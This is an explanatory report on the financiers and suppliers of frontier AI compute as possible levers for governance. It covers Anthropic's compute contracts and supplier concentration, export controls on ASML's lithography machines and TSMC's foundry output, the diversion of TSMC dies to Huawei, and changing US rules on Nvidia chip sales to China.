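# Financiers and suppliers of frontier AI computing as points of leverage for governance

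## Who supplies and who pays for frontier AI computing

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training requires computing capacity, or compute, which comes from tens of thousands of specialised chips running together in data centres. No developer produces all of this itself. Developers rent much of their compute from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, the cloud providers buy chips from a few designers, and the designers have one company in Taiwan make most of their chips. The money comes from technology companies, banks, private lenders, state investment funds, shareholders and, lately, chip suppliers.

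Since so few firms stand between a developer and its chips, people who work on AI policy have asked whether governments, investors or the suppliers could use that position to make developers meet safety conditions or other public ones. A chip maker could refuse a sale. A bank could write a condition into a loan. A government could order either of them to do so. Any supply or funding relationship that somebody can refuse, condition or end in order to change a developer's conduct is, in this debate, a lever. (The financiers' sense of "leverage", borrowed money, is a different thing.)

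The US government already uses the supply of AI chips as leverage. Its export controls, rules that forbid or license the sale of a product abroad, keep the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers. It is much less clear whether anyone could similarly restrict a developer in San Francisco, and that depends first on who sells what to whom.

### From a training run to the machines that print chips

The supply chain is clearest for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it listed its shares in November 2026 and had to describe its supply contracts to investors. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use, compared with $2.38 billion for serving customers. Anthropic runs all its compute as one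 shared pool. If a supplier cut its capacity, Anthropic would therefore decide which activities to reduce, and it might well protect training and ration customers' use.

The supplier closest to a training run is usually a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing capacity. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, put the cloud infrastructure market at $167.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* lists Oracle and Alibaba next at 4% each, followed by SpaceX at 3% and CoreWeave, a specialist in renting out AI chips, at 2%. Anthropic also entered the top ten, with 2%. These shares cover all cloud business, and AI services make up only about a third of it, so they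 are a rough guide to who rents out AI chips. Suppliers and customers are also becoming harder to tell apart. SpaceX, for example, trains its own Grok models and rents chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

Cloud providers and large technology companies lease some of their data centres from developers such as Crusoe, Vantage Data Centers and Related Digital, which build the shell, arrange the power and borrow most of the cost. This is an ordinary property business with many entrants, so if a developer refused a tenant on principle, a rival would soon build the same campus nearby.

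AI chip designers sit further up the supply chain. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, identifies the American company Nvidia as the market leader in graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. AMD sells competing GPUs. Google designs its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), with Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Google once kept its TPUs for its own data centres but now sells whole TPU systems to other operators, and TelecomTV reports that those sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud growth. This matters for governance because a developer in a dispute with Nvidia can turn to another supplier, which was much less true a few years ago.

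An AI chip also needs very fast memory mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe Taiwan's TSMC as the dominant foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC cannot make the most advanced chips without lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with light. As of 2024, the Dutch company ASML was the only producer of the type required.

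The supply chain therefore narrows from dozens of landlords to one machine maker, and it is also geographically concentrated. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed the data-centre regions of six large cloud providers in October 2023 and found them in only 39 countries. Only nine regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, and eight of those were in the United States. The survey left out TPUs and private clusters and counted regions rather than chips, but it suggests that few governments could act on frontier compute through their own territory. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and the United States has most of the chip designers, large clouds and developers.

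### Where the money comes from

The largest technology companies pay for much of their AI spending with earnings from advertising, software and retail, but those earnings no longer cover all of it. *Oracle's Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*, an April 2026 Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, reports that Morgan Stanley analysts expect such cash to cover only about half of the $3 trillion that big technology companies will spend on AI through 2028. The other $1.5 trillion or so has to come from outside financiers, who can in principle set terms.

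Bonds are the largest source so far. The big cloud companies issued more than $100 billion of them in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a note from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Most of these bonds run for more than five years, which limits bondholders' leverage over the companies. A bondholder who dislikes a company's conduct in year two can sell the bond to someone else but ordinarily cannot demand the money back.

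Companies also borrow indirectly through a special purpose vehicle, a company that sponsors create for a single transaction. The vehicle builds or buys a data centre with some equity from its sponsors and a lot of debt. A technology company signs a long lease on the building, and its rent pays the interest. The technology company often holds a minority stake in the vehicle and guarantees some of its obligations, but most of the debt stays off the technology company's balance sheet. The BIS note calls this "shadow borrowing". The lenders are mainly institutions such as insurers and private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly rather than through a bank. Banks also provide funding lines to the vehicles.

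Some financiers appear in several deals. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America arrange construction loans and sell parts of them to other investors, while Pimco, a bond manager, buys data-centre bonds in bulk. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. A loan led by a few large banks can still be spread across many lenders. More than 50 ended up with a share of the $38 billion that Vantage borrowed for two campuses. Where lenders have held back, as some did over Oracle's borrowing to build data centres for OpenAI, it was because they were already heavily exposed to one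 company.

The remaining source is equity, money given in exchange for ownership. Venture and growth investors funded the early years and still lead private rounds. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists ICONIQ as leader of Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, and Coatue and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC as leaders of its $30 billion round in February 2026. Gulf states also invest, including through the Qatar Investment Authority, which took part in the September 2025 round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund co-founded by the state investor Mubadala, was among the first equity backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, alongside the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank. Sovereign funds are odd candidates for enforcing safety conditions because they answer to governments with AI ambitions of their own, though those governments can instruct them.

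None of these funders has much leverage over a developer owned by a rich parent company. Google's AI laboratory gets the money for its next cluster from Alphabet, Google's parent company, which took in $127.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If every bank in New York refused to finance Google's data centres until it accepted some safety condition, Alphabet could pay from cash, reduce its share buybacks, or delay the least urgent sites. The banks could not plausibly stop it, and they have shown no wish to try. In the spring of 2026, Hindustan Times wrote that Wall Street was "largely giving a blank check" to Google, Microsoft and Meta.

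Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported in June 2026 that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, so even Alphabet would rather not pay for everything itself. If that money became more expensive, the build-out might slow. But Alphabet has many uses for cash and many other lenders, so it could easily refuse a lender's condition on how one division trains its models.

Anthropic has no such parent. At the end of September 2026, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments against about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An amended filing of 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion, of which only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing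 Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic expected to net $84.6 billion from its listing and an accompanying share sale, and it then sold the shares above the price it had used for that estimate. Its September cash and the expected proceeds would together cover about three years of payments at that year's rate, before counting revenue. Payments will rise, so this cushion is temporary, but in 2027 Anthropic would have little urgent need to accept a lender's conditions.

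### Counting Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's contracts allow a rough calculation of how much it depends on any one supplier of compute. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of a draft prospectus from October 2026, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, the contracts came to $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's, and up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller providers of Nvidia chips. The public filing that month also included up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX. Anthropic has since revised some of the amounts, and the last column of the table gives the figures from the amendment of 2 November, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

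| Supplier | October 2026, $bn | Share of these contracts | Share squared | 2 November 2026, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 26.3% | 691 | up to 120.5 |
| Google | 111 | 24.2% | 586 | at least 121.3 |
| Amazon | 110 | 24.0% | 576 | 110 |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to 86 | 18.8% | 352 | 85.9 |
| Microsoft | 31 | 6.8% | 46 | at least 44.9 |
| Total | 458.5 | 100% | about 2,250 | 482.6 |

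The total of the squared column is the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration. It is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share, so large suppliers get extra weight. A buyer with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Anthropic scores about 2,250 on the October figures. Nscale and Lambda are separate companies and should be counted separately, which lowers the score to a little under 2,100 if they are treated as equal suppliers. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same concentration, which for Anthropic is between four and five. The November amounts bring the index down to roughly 2,020.

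These numbers are rough because the calculation treats both ceilings ("up to") and floors ("at least") as the amounts Anthropic will pay. Comparing totals also understates how much losing SpaceX would affect Anthropic next year, because SpaceX's contract ends in 2029 and Amazon's in 2036. At full delivery, SpaceX charges about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, while Amazon's minimum averages about $11 billion a year. The table also omits other contracts, including the largest, about $161 billion in rent to Broadcom for TPUs.

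Leaving Broadcom out makes Anthropic's supply look more diversified than it is, because it hides how many of these suppliers deliver the same product. Tom's Hardware gives the type of chip behind each contract, so the November figures can be regrouped by chip design, with Broadcom's leases and an AMD supply agreement worth about $20 billion added. TPUs then account for 43% of the money, Nvidia's chips for 38%, Amazon's for 17% and AMD's for 3%. These shares count everything from Amazon as Trainium, although the filing does not divide Amazon's total by chip. The concentration index rises to about 3,500, equivalent to fewer than three equal suppliers.

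Concentration rises again at the foundry layer. TSMC is the main foundry for all four chip designs, and if it makes every one of these chips, the index there is 10,000. At the lithography layer, the index is 10,000 without that condition. Anthropic deliberately buys from many clouds and several chip designers, which protects it in a dispute with Amazon or Nvidia but not against an earthquake, a war or a government order that stops TSMC. For anyone trying to influence developers, pressure on one cloud provider mostly moves business to the others, while pressure on the foundry affects every developer at once, regardless of its conduct.

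### Suppliers who are also investors

Several of the companies in that chain now own part of Anthropic. At the listing, seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares: Google and Nvidia $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and an arm of TSMC $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. These buyers represent every layer of the chain from cloud to foundry, but not the lithography maker. The shares carry no votes, so the purchase gives the suppliers no say in running Anthropic.

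In circular financing, as arrangements like this are usually called, a supplier invests in a customer or guarantees its debts, and the customer then buys from the supplier. Investors worry that this makes demand look stronger than it is. Anthropic does receive such money, but the $26 billion is only about 3% of its total commitments, and the filing, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*, describes part of Google's $10 billion as money Google had already promised to invest. Other arrangements are more plainly circular. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic may pay the rent it owes Broadcom by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes, which carry 9% interest and can later convert into shares.

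Circular financing helps governance by giving suppliers a reason to look closely at a developer's affairs and a contract in which they could write conditions. It also hinders governance by tying suppliers' balance sheets to the developer's growth, so a supplier that refuses service loses both the sale and value on its shares in the developer.

### Why researchers consider compute governable

The case for governing AI through the computing supply chain rests largely on a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. A shorter essay by three of the co-authors, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), sets out the core argument. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and the essay argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four properties.

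Computing power is detectable because frontier training takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw enormous amounts of electricity, which are hard to hide. It is excludable because a seller can withhold chips from a particular buyer, whereas a published algorithm is available to everybody. It is quantifiable, in chips or in the arithmetic operations a training run uses, so lawmakers can write a threshold into a rule. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties for models trained on more than 10^25 operations. The supply chain is also concentrated, with only one company performing some steps.

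According to Heim and colleagues, these properties mean governments could monitor compute to learn who is building what, steer it toward projects they favour, or withhold it from those who break the rules. They also acknowledge weaknesses. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, so a threshold that catches only frontier models today will miss equally capable ones later. Some specialised models need little compute even now. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations. Governments could also misuse the power to stop dangerous projects by shutting down ones they find inconvenient.

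On efficiency, they reply that the most capable models will still come from whoever has the most compute, as long as more compute keeps producing better models. Two years later, developers are acting as if that were true. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Such commitments don't prove the claim, but they keep the largest developers dependent on the supply chain that Heim and colleagues described.

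The argument applies less well to money than to chips. Money can be quantified, but it is hard to keep from a developer, because a dollar from Blackstone buys the same chip as a dollar from Pimco or from Alphabet's advertising business. Replacing an Nvidia chip with a TPU, by contrast, requires work on the software. Funding also does not depend on a single firm in the way that the chip supply chain depends on ASML. The ties between these companies are only partly visible, even though the companies file with a securities regulator. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentator's reading of the filings, lists eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which both sides name. Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed a contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion that Anthropic's prospectus does not mention.

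### Five questions about any lever

A concentrated supply chain gives someone an opportunity to act, but they may be unable or unwilling to use it. Five questions help assess whether they can and will in a particular case.

1. Who holds the lever? It may be a government, a supplier or an investor, and two of them often share it. When Washington stops Nvidia from selling to a Chinese buyer, the company makes the refusal but the government makes the decision, and Nvidia may be lobbying against it.

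2. What can they see? A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. Heim and colleagues point out that training and customer service leave different traces, since only the latter needs constant traffic. None of this reveals whether a model is dangerous. A foundry or a lithography maker is further away still, and a lender mostly sees accounts and rent payments.

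3. What may they withhold, and by what right? The right can come from a statute, from ownership or from a contract, and without one a refusal is a breach. Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay commitments, meaning that Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract. Such terms penalise a developer that decides to slow down. SpaceX's contract is unusual: after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

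4. How fast can the customer replace them? Substitution, finding another supplier or lender that will not refuse, is quick for small amounts and slow for large ones. When demand outran its contracted capacity in 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at a much higher price. But it normally buys 12 to 18 months ahead, and nobody keeps a spare $37 billion a year of capacity on the shelf in case SpaceX withdraws.

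5. Do they want to use it? Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each contract with the supplier's whole revenue. Anthropic's business comes to about 39% of Broadcom's revenue and 63% of SpaceX's, and for Nscale it is some 23 times everything the company currently earns. Suppliers like these would hurt themselves badly by refusing. For Amazon the figure is 1.5%, for Microsoft 2.1% and for Alphabet 4.1%, so the largest clouds could do without the sales. Amazon, however, also carries a stake in Anthropic on its books at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years.

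## Chip manufacture: ASML's machines and TSMC's customer checks

ASML and TSMC occupy the narrowest part of the AI chip supply chain, and governments have tried to use both companies to keep advanced chips from China. The results differ sharply. As far as anyone has shown, ASML's best machines have never reached a Chinese buyer. TSMC, which needs a US licence to supply the Chinese technology company Huawei, nevertheless made more than two million dies that ended up with Huawei. (A die is a single piece of patterned silicon, and an AI processor may contain several.)

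### What the machines do and why one company makes them

Lithography machines use light to print patterns on a wafer, a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light, and immersion models sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. A factory without EUV can still make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and adds defects.

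Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to operate in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. ASML spent about two decades getting this to work. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML bought Cymer, which makes the light source, in 2013. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help pay for the development. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which compete with ASML in older types of machine, never brought an EUV machine to market. A newcomer would have to replicate ASML's specialised suppliers as well as ASML itself, and would then have only a handful of customers. ASML delivered just 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026).

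### How the Dutch licence lapsed

In 2018, the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) describes the US pressure that followed.

US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. American rules at the time applied to many foreign-made products only if American parts made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, according to one source, found that it fell below the threshold. US officials then tried to persuade the Dutch government to block the sale. Pentagon officials met Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied Prime Minister Mark Rutte that June. When Rutte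 visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology.

The licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government did not renew it, and in January 2020 ASML, which wanted to sell the machine, was still waiting for an answer to a new application. Fortune (2024) attributes the refusal to US rules, but if the audit result was as reported, the US had no rule that could stop the sale. The Dutch government had the power to block it, and the Americans persuaded the Dutch to use that power.

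### Older machines and repairs

ASML could still sell DUV machines to China, and Chinese chipmakers bought many of them. In 2023 the Dutch government began restricting those machines too. It said in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) that it was doing so because advanced chips can contribute to advanced military applications. The rules do not formally single out any country. Officials judge each export application individually rather than banning sales outright, as the government explained in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

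Official notices, among them the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) and ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), give these main steps after 2019:

| Date | Change | Government |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Licence duty for the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines | Netherlands |
| October 2023 | New rule on the older 1970i and 1980i for some advanced plants | United States |
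| By January 2024 | Part of ASML's licence for the 2050i and 2100i withdrawn | Netherlands |
| September 2024 | Licensing of the 1970i and 1980i moves to The Hague | Netherlands |
| April 2025 | Licence duty for some measuring and inspection equipment | Netherlands |

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department in effect cut the 25% threshold for American content to zero for machines bound for advanced chip production, with an exception for countries that controlled the machines themselves. XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* describes the justification as the presence of some American parts in the two machines. The Dutch adopted their own control in 2024, which gave Washington the restriction it wanted and returned licensing power to the Netherlands. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) confirmed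 that the company would from then on apply to The Hague for licences.

China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Advance notice of export controls probably contributed to the rise. The Dutch announced their DUV controls in March 2023, six months before they took effect, and TechSpot reports that ASML's faster deliveries in the interval annoyed US officials. In 2025, China still accounted for 29.1% of ASML's net sales, according to Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. That was about €9.5 billion of the €32.7 billion total ASML reported. The share fell to 19% in the first nine months of 2026.

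Maintenance gives governments a separate source of leverage, because a chip factory needs repairs, spare parts and software updates for years after it buys a machine. US companies may not service restricted equipment in China. In April 2024, Fortune reported that the Biden administration wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing it too, including machines sold before the Dutch controls. Two years later the Dutch and Japanese governments were still resisting, according to The Straits Times' *US tells ASML it is concerned China may have top chip tool*, and American toolmakers were complaining that the difference in rules put them at a disadvantage.

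The US Congress may soon decide the question. The MATCH Act, which senators introduced in April 2026, would cover all immersion machines and their servicing at designated Chinese plants. The Senate version would give the US 150 days, with a possible 90 more, to negotiate matching controls with its allies. If the talks failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose American restrictions on the allies' equipment. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports.

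Congressional leaders have nonetheless agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in December 2026 that negotiators had softened the servicing clause, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

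### The foreign direct product rule

The US foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made, so it can cover chips that contain no American parts. If the manufacturer used specified American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from them, the US can require a licence even when the product is designed by foreigners and made and sold abroad. TSMC's factories run on tools from American companies such as Applied Materials, so the rule can cover its chips.

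The government attaches this rule to particular buyers, destinations or products. In 2020, it used a new version against Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X, points out that the Commerce Department has since extended the rule to chipmaking equipment. That extension, from December 2024, exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The newsletter opposes the MATCH Act, arguing that the president already has enough power to press the Dutch and bargains better without a deadline from Congress. The 2019 case is good evidence for this argument, but the long stalemate over servicing weakens it.

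Companies have strong reasons to obey the rule, because the US can cut violators off from American tools and customers. But even a supplier that wants to comply must find out who is buying.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 AI processor before the 2020 restrictions. Huawei later released a successor, the 910B, which outsiders believed SMIC was making in China.

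Sophgo, a chip designer in Xiamen, China, connected with the cryptocurrency-machine maker Bitmain, ordered dies from TSMC. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* notes that Sophgo was not on a US restricted list. A check of its name would therefore have raised no alarm. TSMC made and delivered the dies. They then reached Huawei, which put them into its processors.

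In October 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B and found a TSMC die that nobody at the border had caught. TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. Sophgo denied any links to Huawei.

TSMC could have learned more from the design and size of Sophgo's order than from the customer's name. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* reports that the chip closely resembled Huawei's Ascend 910, which TSMC had manufactured itself. Comparing the design with its old files might have exposed the order. The order's size might have exposed it too, since Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by SemiWiki, estimated that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, a lot for a little-known designer.

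Patel put the number of dies at around 2.9 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two such dies, so these totals would supply between 1 million and 1.45 million processors, before losses in assembly.

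### What the US then required of foundries

In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Sophgo on its restricted list and issued new rules for foundries. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip it makes with advanced processes (roughly 16 nanometres and below) is a restricted AI chip, and so needs a licence for a customer like Sophgo. It can overcome this presumption if, for example, the designer is on an approved or authorised list, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also collect know-your-customer information on some newer designers and report it to the government.

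This rule is a sensible fix. Sophgo could lie about who would use its chip, but it would have found it much harder to lie about how many transistors TSMC had printed on it. The rule also makes the foundry responsible when evidence is missing, whereas a name check lets an unknown customer through by default. It still relies on packaging companies to report honestly, and a chip that passes as harmless when it leaves the foundry can be resold. It also does nothing about chips that SMIC makes.

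### Three hundred machines and two million dies

ASML's task is much easier than TSMC's, as the 2026 dispute over its EUV machines shows. In April, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders that he was concerned one of the machines might have reached China. ASML replied that it knew of 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 that customers had retired, and that none of them was in China.

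ASML can make such a claim because it stays involved with its machines after selling them. Its employees maintain them, its systems detect a lost connection, and customers cannot move one without its help. The most advanced models weigh 180 tonnes, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. A die, by contrast, fits in a pocket, needs no maintenance and sends no signal back to the foundry. Patel's figures imply that Huawei paid roughly $170 for the silicon in each die, so the $150 million that an EUV machine cost in 2019 would buy about 870,000 of them.

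Even this unusually good tracking did not satisfy senior US officials, who told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had sent EUV transport equipment and components to China. The officials declined to produce the evidence, and ASML denied the allegation. They did not claim to have proof that a complete machine was there. The public evidence favours ASML, although the company cannot easily prove that there is no such machine anywhere in China.

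ASML's system also tracks only hardware, not what former employees know. Chinese scientists built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers, according to a December 2025 Reuters report cited in IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026).

### Does refusal speed up a rival industry?

That prototype is the best piece of evidence for the most common objection to export controls, that refusing to sell gives China a reason to build its own. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has made this argument against the MATCH Act. He obviously has an interest, but sales figures give his argument some support. The broker Bernstein, quoted in Hindustan Times, estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

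However, the prototype Reuters described was far from being a production machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. Chinese toolmakers have also advanced much less in lithography than in other equipment. More than seven years after the licence lapsed, SMIC still makes its most advanced chips with DUV.

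Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer are usable when SMIC makes them with repeated exposures, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC must therefore process twice as many wafers for the same number of good chips, and the repeated exposures also make each wafer slower to produce. David Dai of Bernstein thinks Chinese manufacturers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the machines they have. SMIC's low yields also help explain why Huawei went to such trouble to use Sophgo to get chips from TSMC, a better-equipped foundry, which it managed for a while because TSMC's screening failed.

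This makes China's AI-chip output difficult to interpret. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026. The second figure suggests rapid growth, but not all Huawei processors contain Chinese-made dies. Notebookcheck reports that a teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so some of the output came from stocks that Huawei will eventually exhaust. Patel expected memory to run short next, since Chinese producers were far from making the fast type in volume.

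China would quite possibly have tried to build these machines even without export controls. While ASML's licence application was still pending, Alper and colleagues described chipmaking as a national priority on which China was spending tens of billions of dollars. The controls added customers for Chinese machine makers. Chinese factories have little reason to accept an inferior local machine when they can buy from ASML, but those that can't may become the local maker's first serious customers.

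The case for refusing to sell China EUV machines is stronger than the case for refusing nearly all DUV machines. China had no domestic alternative to EUV, and ASML had no Chinese EUV revenue to lose. DUV sales to China help pay for ASML's research, and Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate. A ban on servicing could also backfire. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that a Chinese company would take over the maintenance, hire ASML's local staff and dismantle the machines to learn from them. The bill's supporters can answer that Chinese factories now use DUV machines to make AI chips, and that SMIC would struggle to expand without more of them.

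Defenders of the controls also reply that they wanted only a delay. Bocconi University's Institute for European Policymaking, in *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip*, describes US policy since 2018 as an attempt to gain time to fill gaps in American technology. On that view, a working Chinese EUV machine in 2030 would not make the 2019 refusal a mistake. This is a fair reply for EUV, where the delay is already long, but it could excuse almost any control unless defenders say how much delay they expect and how they will use it.

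### Denying chips to a rival is a different aim from safety

The Dutch and American governments adopted these measures to keep a military capability from a rival state, not to make AI developers more careful. SMIC would still be refused an EUV machine if its customers tested their models for dangerous abilities, and Huawei would stay on the restricted list even if it published a safety policy. The refusals may limit how many powerful models China can train, which could reduce some risks, but they set no safety conditions for Chinese developers and leave American developers free to buy whatever TSMC can make.

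Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long, worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The ASML case suggests that governments could monitor chipmaking machines for this purpose. But they would also have to restrict TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which current policy favours, and the US would have to put pressure on its own industry as well.

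Such controls would also affect every AI developer at once, as any pressure on the foundry does, along with phone makers, because foundries use the same machines for phone chips. Stopping new EUV sales would take effect slowly, since the 48 machines delivered in 2025 equal only about 15% of those in operation in spring 2026. Machines already installed would keep printing chips, so a government that wanted faster results would have to stop ASML's engineers from maintaining them.

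## Chip sales: Nvidia in China and the United Arab Emirates

TSMC manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, but Nvidia sells them, and US policy on those sales has changed direction far more often than US policy on ASML's machines. Since 2022, US officials have barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, restricted the weaker chips it designed as replacements, and then allowed those again. They later licensed a stronger chip in return for a quarter of the revenue, but China's government kept out most of the shipments. US officials have also offered large numbers of the newest chips to a state-backed company in the United Arab Emirates that accepted conditions. The company agreed to give up its Chinese equipment and may change its owners.

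### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department controls AI chips mainly by performance. A seller needs a licence for any chip above a set limit, and the department usually refused licences for sales to Chinese buyers. Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limit, so the department tightened it, as Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* recounts. Nvidia then made the H20 for China. In April 2025 the department required licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

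| Date | What US officials decided | What it meant for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips bound for China | Lost Chinese sales of its best chips and designed weaker ones |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, also covering the Middle East and Chinese companies' operations abroad | Lost the weaker chips and designed the H20 |
| January 2025 | Licences for AI chips worldwide (the "Diffusion Rule") | Escaped the rule in May 2025, when the Trump administration dropped it |
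| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Took the $5.5 billion charge |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, for 15% of the revenue | Regained the right to sell a weak chip |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, for 25% | Sold $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter to October 2026 |
| November 2026 | Licences for five more countries, and for data centres that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Expected no loss, because other buyers were waiting |

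Nvidia lost a market it had dominated because of the controls. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that Nvidia once held about 95% of China's advanced chip market, and that China once accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue. Yet in early 2026 Nvidia reported revenue growth of 73% and forecast growth of about 77% for the next quarter, assuming no data-centre sales to China.

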